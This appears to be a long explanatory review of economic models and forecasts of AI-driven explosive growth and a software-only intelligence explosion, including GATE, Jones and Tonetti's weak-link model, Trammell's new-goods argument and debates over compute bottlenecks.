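| Share of tasks people still do | Elasticity 2/3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 1/3 |
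|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000-fold | 400-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 64-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity of 1/3 pessimistic, because a survey of studies of the US economy gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. But those studies measured how easily capital replaces labour, which may differ from how easily one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti, who model weak links among tasks, find that automation speeds up growth only slowly.

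The formula also assumes that AI can do almost any task. At the time of the review, all the world's computing hardware could have run perhaps 100 million AI workers at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. The jump could not happen until many more chips were built.

### How speed turns a jump into growth

A hundredfold rise in output would count as explosive growth only if it took less than about 18 years.

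| Time for output to rise a hundredfold | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 58% |
| 17.5 years | 30% |
| 30 years | 17% |
| 50 years | under 10% |

A smaller jump has to happen faster to amount to growth of 30% a year. The eightfold rise in the most pessimistic case in the earlier table would have to take less than eight years.

Growth near the end can be much faster than these averages. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that AI takes over 1% of today's tasks every year. When people still do half of all tasks, output grows by about 4% a year. When they do only 8%, it grows by about 30%, because each newly automated task removes a large part of what was still limiting output. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that automation will be slow. They think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and that the period between AI's first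 noticeable effect on the economy and full automation would last at most 30 to 40 years.

Their answer assumes that automation keeps the same pace until the last tasks are automated. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth stays at 30% only if AI takes over about 12% of the remaining human tasks every year. If the last tasks are the hardest, AI might take over only 2% a year, and growth would then stay at about 4% however few tasks were left. Anyone who forecasts explosive growth from partial automation therefore needs a reason to expect that the hard tasks will be automated quickly too.

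Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates that automating office work will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It predicts that people will remain legally responsible for what AI does, and notes that many jobs combine thinking with physical presence. That growth would be very fast for a rich country but not explosive, and the estimate doesn't cover what would happen after AI took over the remaining work.

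### Regulation

Governments could keep growth below 30% by slowing automation without banning it. They might limit large training runs, restrict the data that companies can use, or require a person to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. Training the most capable systems takes a lot of hardware, which makes it easier to monitor than most software. A visible disaster could also create the political will for such limits.

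Erdil and Besiroglu still think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and by "unlikely" they mean a probability of 10 to 33%. The possible gains from AI are far larger than those from any recent invention, and governments will also want it for their armed forces. Better software keeps reducing the hardware a given ability requires, so a lasting ban would need more and more surveillance. They expect control of AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

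Their main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s, the law barred skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals. It is much weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, as rules about AI in hospitals would.

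Davidson argues that a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough, though gross world product would take some time to reflect this. If a country that produces a tenth of world output grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would reach 30% after about seven years. A small permissive country would take longer, and would still need chips, materials and customers from elsewhere.

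### Land, energy and the speed of building

Land and energy would eventually limit growth, but the economy could grow a lot before reaching those limits. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, so even if every unit of output needed as much built-up land as it does today, the economy could grow by 30% a year for about 16 years before covering all of it.

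These totals don't show how fast anyone could put up the buildings and solar panels. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods, and about 15% in its best years, while catching up with richer countries. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double the higher figure. Davidson adds that some businesses already grow by 30% a year and that biological populations can grow faster still. But a business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, whereas the world economy has to produce everything it uses.

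Scarce resources also affect the increasing-returns argument. If investment can't add to land or minerals, the exponent β on everything else falls below 1. Growth still accelerates as long as β stays above 0.68, meaning that the fixed inputs have a combined exponent below 0.32. However, this calculation treats the exponents as constant. If machines are poor substitutes for land or minerals, the scarce input matters more as machines accumulate, and β keeps falling.

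Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate roughly how likely a new bottleneck is. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the beginnings of agriculture, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. Applying a statistical rule for rare events, they get a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold. After looking at land, energy and capital in detail, they lower this to "unlikely".

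### Goods that people want from people

Customers may want a human therapist or teacher even when an AI system would do the job as well. Computers play better chess than any person, yet people still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such work as tasks that AI can never take over, so the earlier formula for partial automation applies. They guess that these tasks make up 5 to 10% of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise 2,000-fold or more. They judge it very unlikely (1 to 10%) that this preference would prevent explosive growth.

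Hanson had tested a similar case, in which jobs that only people can do keep a fifth of labour's original weight in his model. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. That growth rate is still well above the threshold for explosive growth.

Both calculations use today's preferences to predict what people would want if they were a hundred times richer. Once machines had made other goods almost free, people might spend most of their money on human attention, old paintings and quiet beaches, which more machines could not supply.

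### New goods can hold down measured growth

Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks economists have mostly overlooked another brake on growth. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) begins with a strong case for explosive growth. If robots can make everything, including more robots, the economy's growth rate is the savings rate times the number of robots that one robot can build in a year. That number could be very high, since an octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year.

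But growth in real gross domestic product, a country's output adjusted for inflation, is the average growth rate of all the goods people buy, weighted by how much they spend on each. Trammell imagines an economy that makes only food and grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well. As they get their fill of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, so measured growth falls towards 1%.

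An automated economy could do this repeatedly. Output of every existing good might soar while people moved their spending to newer goods that were still scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu considered whether official statistics would miss explosive growth and thought it unlikely, because past errors in measuring output have been small. Trammell argues instead that measured growth could stay low even if statisticians made no errors.

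Explosive growth in gross world product is therefore a poor test of whether AI has transformed the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead considers growth in physical output, such as manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, which is easier to measure when many new products appear. For some purposes, Trammell suggests measuring energy use. By such measures, a world in which robots build robots could be growing explosively even if gross world product rose by only 5% a year.

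### How likely is explosive growth?

Trammell gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently caps growth before it reaches ten times today's rate. If AI automates everything, he still sees a one in four chance that growth never exceeds that level, partly because of new goods. Together these give even odds that growth ever exceeds ten times today's rate.

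Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI can replace human workers, and at about 30% overall by 2100. Economists in a survey he examined were far more doubtful. All of them saw at least a 90% chance that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, but they weren't asked to consider advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds to two different claims. In their introduction, the claim is that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen this century. In their discussion, it is that growth will be explosive if near-complete automation arrives. Both estimates can be right only because "about as likely as not" covers anything from 33 to 66% on their scale. If the chance of such AI this century were 80%, a 50% chance overall would mean about a 63% chance once it arrived. They are firmer that anything under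 20% is unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks.

A 50% chance of explosive growth is also higher than their verdicts on the individual objections might suggest. They judge five of the nine objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and the other four very unlikely to. If the objections were independent, the chance that none would prevent it would be between 9 and 57%, or about 27% using values near the middle of the probability range for each verdict.

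Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections tend to be right or wrong together. If very large numbers of capable AI workers are good at finding ways around obstacles, they will probably overcome several. If they are not, automation will be slower, the gains smaller, and governments will find AI easier to regulate. Several of the objections also depend on the same uncertain number, the elasticity of substitution between the work AI can do and the work it can't.

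## How fast does growth get while some tasks still need people?

In models of gradual automation, growth could stay near 2% a year for decades or pass 20% while some tasks still need people, depending mainly on how quickly AI takes over the other tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in Epoch AI's GATE model, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, average income in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

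Both models have weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so the gap must have some further cause.

### How GATE turns investment into growth

Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025 and set out its equations in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested.

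The model measures computing power as "effective compute", the number of calculations that developers can run, adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many calculations, effective compute doubles. Spending on chips, chip research or software research increases it. Costs rise steeply if the stock of chips grows too quickly, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

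At the start, AI can do 10% of the tasks in the economy. Let C be the effective compute behind the most capable system. Once C passes a threshold, AI's share of tasks rises with the logarithm of C:

share of tasks AI can do = 10% + 90% × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log C₁ − log C₀)

By default, new automation begins at about 10^30.5 calculations, and AI can do every task at 10^36.5. Between those points, each tenfold increase lets AI do another 15% of tasks. The higher figure comes from a 2020 forecast based partly on the human brain and on evolution. Epoch AI's researchers allow it to be 3,000 times lower or 30,000 times higher.

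In the model's starting year, the largest training run used about 5 × 10^25 calculations, about 60,000 times less than C₀. Developers can close part of this gap by letting a system compute for longer on each task, which is worth at most about 300 times more training. Larger training runs and better software must supply the remaining factor of 200.

The next step converts computing power into workers:

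AI workers on a task = computing power assigned to the task ÷ computing power that one AI worker needs

In GATE, the easiest task needs 10^15 calculations a year and the hardest needs 10^24. For a task 30% of the way up this range on a logarithmic scale, one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when GATE was released, could do the work of about 60,000 people if the AI system had enough training. For the hardest task, replacing one worker would take more than 30 of these chips. Work on the easier tasks therefore becomes almost free long before AI can do the hardest ones.

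Finally, work and capital produce output:

output = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W = [average over all tasks of (people + AI workers on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is ordinary capital, A is total factor productivity, which stays constant, and W is the total amount of work done. ρ sets the strength of the weak links, and its default value of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61. The similarity to the 0.65 in the first formula is a coincidence. Epoch AI's researchers chose the default from roughly the middle of the range in the survey that Erdil and Besiroglu also used. That survey covers substitution between capital and labour rather than between tasks.

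Because ρ is negative, a task that AI does in enormous quantity almost drops out of the average, and W depends on the tasks that are still scarce. Suppose AI work is unlimited on every task AI can do, and displaced workers all move to other tasks. W then rises by a factor of only 1.9 when AI goes from 10% to 30% of tasks. Under these conditions, growth of 20% a year can't last long unless AI keeps taking over new tasks.

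### Fast growth from partial automation

With the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, at 30% a year, requires AI that can do about 50 to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had not expected such fast growth so far from full automation. They concluded that sceptics overrate "Baumol effects", economists' name for the way slow-improving work holds back the rest of the economy.

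They then tried to slow growth in the model by adding three frictions. The first keeps developers from capturing all the benefits of their research, so they invest less in it. The second makes investors unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. The third is the severe assumption that displaced workers never move to another task. If AI work were unlimited, raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 40% would multiply W by 2.8 if all displaced workers moved, but by only 1.9 if none did.

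With all three frictions, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. East Asian economies grew about this fast in their best years of the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around when AI can do everything.

Other results are harder to believe. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of everything it produced. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest investment plans at the time, came to $500 billion.

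Investment in GATE is huge because an imaginary planner, rather than companies or banks, decides how much to invest. The planner knows how AI will develop and wants to make people as well off as possible over time. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner will pay a great deal to bring full automation forward by even a year or two. The first two frictions reduce AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than the world spends now.

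Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may instead know of obstacles missing from the model. Either way, the mismatch weakens the headline result, since AI takes over tasks so quickly in GATE partly because the planner spends so much. If investment were closer to its real level, AI would take longer to get from 30% of tasks to 40%, and growth along the way would be slower. The 20% figure depends on rapid automation, and an economy that reached the same share of tasks slowly would grow much less.

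### What GATE leaves out

In GATE, businesses use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it at a worthwhile cost. The model therefore shows that growth could become explosive before AI can do everything, if businesses adopted AI without delay. It doesn't show that growth could also become explosive if AI spread slowly, which is what the broad-automation gradualists believe.

GATE also leaves out robots. It ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and doesn't distinguish office work, such as writing a contract, from physical work, such as fixing a roof. This may matter little for the result at 30% of tasks, since office work might make up most of that share. But it would be hard for AI to do 50 to 70% of all tasks without doing a lot of physical work, so the explosive growth result depends on robots that the model doesn't include.

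Other omissions make growth too slow. Total factor productivity never rises in the model, so AI can't speed up research outside computing, such as medicine or materials science. GATE also effectively excludes a software-only intelligence explosion, because software can improve that quickly in the model only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate. *GATE* explains that letting AI raise general productivity would often make output infinite at a finite date, which the model's solution method can't handle.

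The economist Ben Golub praised GATE in a review for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it, but thought the fixed value of ρ was a significant limitation. An AI system might at first do routine work that makes an experienced employee more valuable, and a later version might supervise or replace that employee. How people and AI depend on each other would then change during the period GATE covers. Golub suspected that many of the model's broad conclusions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. The model also leaves out new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs.

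Golub also questioned whether the world does too little AI research. Developers have too little incentive to do research because they don't receive all the benefits of their discoveries, but they also don't bear all the dangers, which pushes them to do too much. GATE's frictions cover only the benefits, so even someone who trusts the rest of the model has good reason not to treat $25 trillion as a target.

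Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give a desired answer. But leaving out a known bottleneck also affects the answer, and slow adoption is the best-documented bottleneck in the history of technology. Their conclusion is more cautious than their headline numbers. They argue that any estimate of the chance that growth exceeds 30% a year this century should fall between 1% and 99%.

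### Weak links since 1950

Jones and Tonetti start from history. One of Jones's examples of a weak link is the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although the rest of the shuttle worked. Another is the Dutch company ASML's machines, which makers of advanced chips depend on.

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. As Jones and Tonetti describe that model, the modeller chooses how fast machines take over tasks from people, and neither people nor machines get better at any given task. Bottlenecks can then keep growth modest even as machines take over more tasks, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

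Computers offer some evidence that such bottlenecks are real. Computing power has increased enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. That share would have grown if computers could easily stand in for everything else. When the elasticity is below 1, it should fall as computing gets cheaper.

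In Jones and Tonetti's model, a business automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterward because the machine improves faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

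These estimates depend on knowing which tasks machines were doing in each year, and no agency collects such data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far producers had automated them. It estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The published instructions for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from a query about agriculture. If automation was actually half as fast as the tool estimated, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change.

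### Growth that accelerates slowly

In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti projected that output per person would be only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than under constant growth. In March, they lowered the elasticity and replaced this forecast with two scenarios. In one, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, and in the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), describes a later version with an even lower elasticity.

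| Version | Elasticity | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | Main forecast | Output per person 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | AI continues the historical pattern | Income 13% higher by 2060; growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | The whole economy automates like the computer industry | Growth above 6% a year by 2030 and near 10% by 2040 |
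| Later version, described by Bayesian Investor | 0.2 | Fastest scenario | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |

In the March version's fast scenario, growth keeps rising after 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, a sign that the model has reached its limits. Jones sums up the work in his slides by saying that growth could indeed explode, but slowly.

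The model accelerates because automation also speeds up research, and research makes machines better at more tasks. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with a number Φ (phi). If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ is about 2 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. If Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1% a year, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, although it takes far longer than a century to get there. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9%. If Φ stayed at 0.95 but population grew by only 0.25% a year, the default in GATE, growth would settle at just under 5%. A chatbot's estimates of past automation don't determine Φ precisely enough to choose between these outcomes.

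Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the slow scenario. But in that scenario the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so several more decades of ordinary growth would not show which path the economy was on.

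Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI did an unlimited amount of all the work that people can do remotely on a computer. They assume this work earns half of all pay, which is a third of national income. Output would then rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, and by half with an elasticity of 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same formula implies that output would rise by about half at the lower elasticity and double at the higher one. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the estimates that assume idle workers may be closer to the truth for the first years. The higher estimates become more plausible over decades, as workers retrain and young people choose different careers.

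### The next ten years

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made a much lower estimate, that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be at most 1% higher than without AI by his estimate, and about 7% higher by theirs.

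Jones and Tonetti's January forecast falls between these estimates. A 4% gain in output per person over twenty years is about 0.2 points of extra growth a year, though output per person can rise faster than total factor productivity.

Estimates for a single decade can't show whether growth will eventually explode. In the January model, growth barely changes at first but rises to at least 5% a year in every scenario. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore compatible with a radical outcome later in the century, but it conflicts with GATE's default settings, under which growth exceeds 20% within the decade he considered.

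### Why the two models disagree

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay about Jones and Tonetti's January draft, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. Weak links do matter, but the speed of automation seems to matter more. When machines can do an almost unlimited amount of work on the tasks they have taken over, and other capital keeps pace, both models give nearly the same formula:

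growth from automation ≈ x ÷ (1 − σ)

The table shows the growth that results from each combination of x, the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that x has been about 1.7% in US private business since 1950, and use 4% for the computer industry. GATE's 20% growth corresponds to an x of roughly 7%, or more if other capital lags behind.

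| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 (GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 4% (computer industry) | 5.9% | 8.3% | 11% |
| 7% (GATE at 20% growth) | 11% | 15% | 20% |

At the historical speed of automation, replacing Jones and Tonetti's elasticity with GATE's raises growth from 2.5% to 4.4%. Keeping their elasticity but using GATE's speed raises it to 11% instead. This suggests that speed matters more than elasticity, contrary to Bayesian Investor's view that the slow growth in Jones's results comes almost entirely from the elasticity. Over several decades, the elasticity has a further effect because extra output funds the research that automates the next tasks.

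The models predict such different speeds of growth because they define automation differently. Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated when producers use machines for it, so their historical rate already includes delays caused by old buildings, scarce skills and cautious managers. Their slow scenario thus assumes that AI will spread roughly as earlier machines did. In GATE, Epoch AI's researchers count the tasks that AI is able to do and let the planner put it to work immediately.

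The economists' fast scenario is the closest of these to what the broad-automation gradualists expect. In it, growth rises over decades, passes the rates of the East Asian booms and then becomes explosive, with weak links slowing it throughout. The economists' paper on how weak links slow growth therefore supports the gradualists better than Epoch AI's own model does.

However, the scenario's growth is already faster than actual growth. It starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, whereas output per hour in US business rose by 2.2% in 2025. It also passes 5% sooner than either Barnett or Erdil forecast.

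### Will AI move faster than earlier machines?

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post's main argument is that AI systems now learn in a general way, so progress on one task carries over to others. Earlier machines had to be designed for each job. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change.

This is a reasonable objection to any forecast based on past automation. But the post also assumes that robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Its evidence is mostly about work on computers, such as the evaluation group METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. Bayesian Investor says the pattern will extend to physical work, because robot software mainly needs more data and computing power and the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.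 That engineering can still take many years, and manufacturers would also have to build enormous numbers of robots.

Automation could also speed up when AI becomes able to do a step that separates others it can already do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. If an insurance claim passes through ten steps and AI can do all but the fifth, an employee has to check the work so far, do the fifth step and hand the claim back. Once AI can do the fifth step, it can process the whole claim without an employee.

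A small improvement in AI can therefore raise productivity a lot. A business might even give AI a step that people do better, so that AI can do a series of steps without interruption. If many jobs work like this, AI would have little effect on measured productivity for some time and then raise it suddenly, and the slow pace of past automation would be a poor guide. The model does not predict when this would happen, and the same reasoning implies that one hard-to-automate step can keep a person in the job for years.

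Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten or caring for a confused patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor replies that the economy could expand without automating this kind of work, and that after 2030 growth will mostly be limited by things like energy. This is impossible in Jones and Tonetti's model because they assume that every task is essential to output. In practice, robots could build more robots and power stations without any help from kindergarten teachers, so physical output could still grow explosively, even if spending shifted towards teachers and other human services and this kept measured growth low.

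## Could AI speed up its own research without the wider economy?

AI can speed up its own research before it has changed much else, and by late 2026 it was probably doing so at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. It is much less clear that this could keep building on itself without a growing supply of chips. That depends on how far extra research effort can make up for limited computing power, and a study of AI companies' spending produced two opposite results.

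### The loop in AI 2027

The best-known account of the feedback loop is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. Lifland retells it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, by early 2026 software progress with AI's help is 1.5 times as fast as human researchers could manage alone. By early 2027 AI can do nearly all of a leading company's coding. Each generation of AI then helps the company build the next one faster, and within about a year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Robots that build more robots don't transform the physical economy until 2028.

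The broad-automation gradualists expect the opposite order, with ordinary work changing first and research speeding up later.

AI can speed up its own research on a fixed stock of chips because better software lets each chip do more work. Suppose a company's chips can run 100,000 AI researchers. If those researchers find a way to do the same work with half the computation, the same chips can run 200,000. Better software can also make each AI researcher more capable.

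In December 2025 the group behind the scenario published a more detailed model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of computing power for them, so further improvements in coding matter less and less. The fastest explosions in the model come from improving taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

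The new model put the full automation of coding in about 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. Most of the delay came from a more careful treatment of how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. The model's three-year figure is 43%. He raised it partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He therefore expects broad automation to keep progress going if the software loop stalls.

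### When the loop accelerates

AI researchers would add to the research effort, but each new improvement would also be harder to find than the last. The balance between these effects depends on the "returns to research", r. If research effort doubles, software efficiency eventually rises by a factor of:

2^r

Software efficiency here means how little computation a given level of ability requires. If r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles efficiency, so the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the loop gradually dies out.

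Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months and that extra researchers never get in each other's way. If r is 2, the next three doublings take 2.8 months, 2 months and 1.4 months, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite in the fourteenth month. If r is 0.5, those doublings take 8, 16 and 32 months.

The condition is closely related to the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's increasing-returns argument, λ/φ + β > 1. Here r is λ/φ, and β is zero because investment adds no chips, so λ/φ alone has to exceed 1. In a fully automated economy, β might be close to 1, and growth would then accelerate even if new ideas contributed only a little. Someone can therefore consistently expect explosive growth from broad automation and doubt a software-only explosion.

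The value of r for AI software could be well above the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' work implies for the American economy. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error). All three central estimates were above 1, but the ranges were wide and extended below 1.

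Ho and Whitfill distrust these figures. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to research on images. Efficiency was also hard to measure, because they had only an average growth rate and had to assume steady progress.

### Why chips might hold research back

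Gradualists mainly object that AI research needs more than researchers. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that it also needs data, and computing power to run experiments. If a company multiplied its research staff many times over and changed nothing else, the new staff would spend most of their time waiting for results. He also thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because it involves much more than writing code.

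To support the point about experiments, Erdil and Barnett note in their article for Epoch AI that, of the software fields they consider, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress in efficiency. Both have grown three- to fourfold a year. They accept that this match can't show how much researchers need the computing power. Heavy investment in AI would also explain it, since the money paid for more researchers as well as more chips.

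Many important innovations also seem to work only at large scale. Anson Ho reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. One set of experiments compared the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about 6 times less computing power to reach the same quality in training runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations implies a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from two innovations.

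If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as training runs get larger. A company with a fixed stock of chips would stop getting these further gains. But the largest of these experiments used 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extending the trend to training runs 100,000 times larger.

Better training data may explain much of the rest, and Ho thinks it may account for most software progress. In their joint article, he and Whitfill suggested that a large role for data would make a software-only explosion less likely. In his later article, Ho raises the opposite possibility, that AI could drive an explosion by building better simulated tasks for other AI to learn from. The effect depends on where the data comes from. AI can write programming exercises and check the answers by itself, but it can't learn how a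 hospital ward runs without information from a hospital.

### What unlimited researchers could do

How much the shortage of chips matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Let L be research labour and C computing power, each set to 1 today and given equal weight. Research input is then:

research input = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Erdil and Barnett take an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. This makes ρ about −0.43. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers, L, grows. With unlimited researchers and the same chips, research input would reach 2^(1/0.43), or about five times today's level. If the elasticity were 1 or more, research input would grow without limit as researchers were added.

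| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research input | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity were 0.7, progress could at first be about five times as fast. But research input could rise no further, while new ideas would keep getting harder to find. If r is 1, progress would return to its original pace after software efficiency had improved fivefold. This fits Erdil and Barnett's statement that an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

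The ceiling also depends on giving computing power and people equal weight. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and one-third on people. With those weights and an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling drops from 5 to about 2.6.

Even at an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling, fixed chips weaken the loop. For progress to accelerate, the returns to research, r, multiplied by labour's share must exceed 1. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since late 2022, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, which falls to 0.32 when multiplied by a labour share of one-third.

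Ho now thinks software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. With the same inputs, a tenfold improvement would make r about 2, or 0.67 after the adjustment, which is still too low for an explosion. Efficiency would have to improve about thirtyfold a year to reach the threshold, which is within Ho's range but well above his best guess.

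### Forethought's replies

The fullest reply is Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson, whose earlier work on explosive growth emphasised machines that replace workers, argues that we can learn little about AI research from manufacturing figures.

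Economists typically estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also tend to come from short periods, and over longer ones businesses find ways to make better use of the plentiful input. A factory might need years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

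Most estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI systems that do research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median respondent guessed that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The sample is tiny and the answers are guesses, but researcher quality plausibly matters, because a better researcher can choose a more informative experiment or stop a failing one early, which saves computing power.

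If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can also test twice as many models of a given ability. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of researchers, so no fixed input holds research back.

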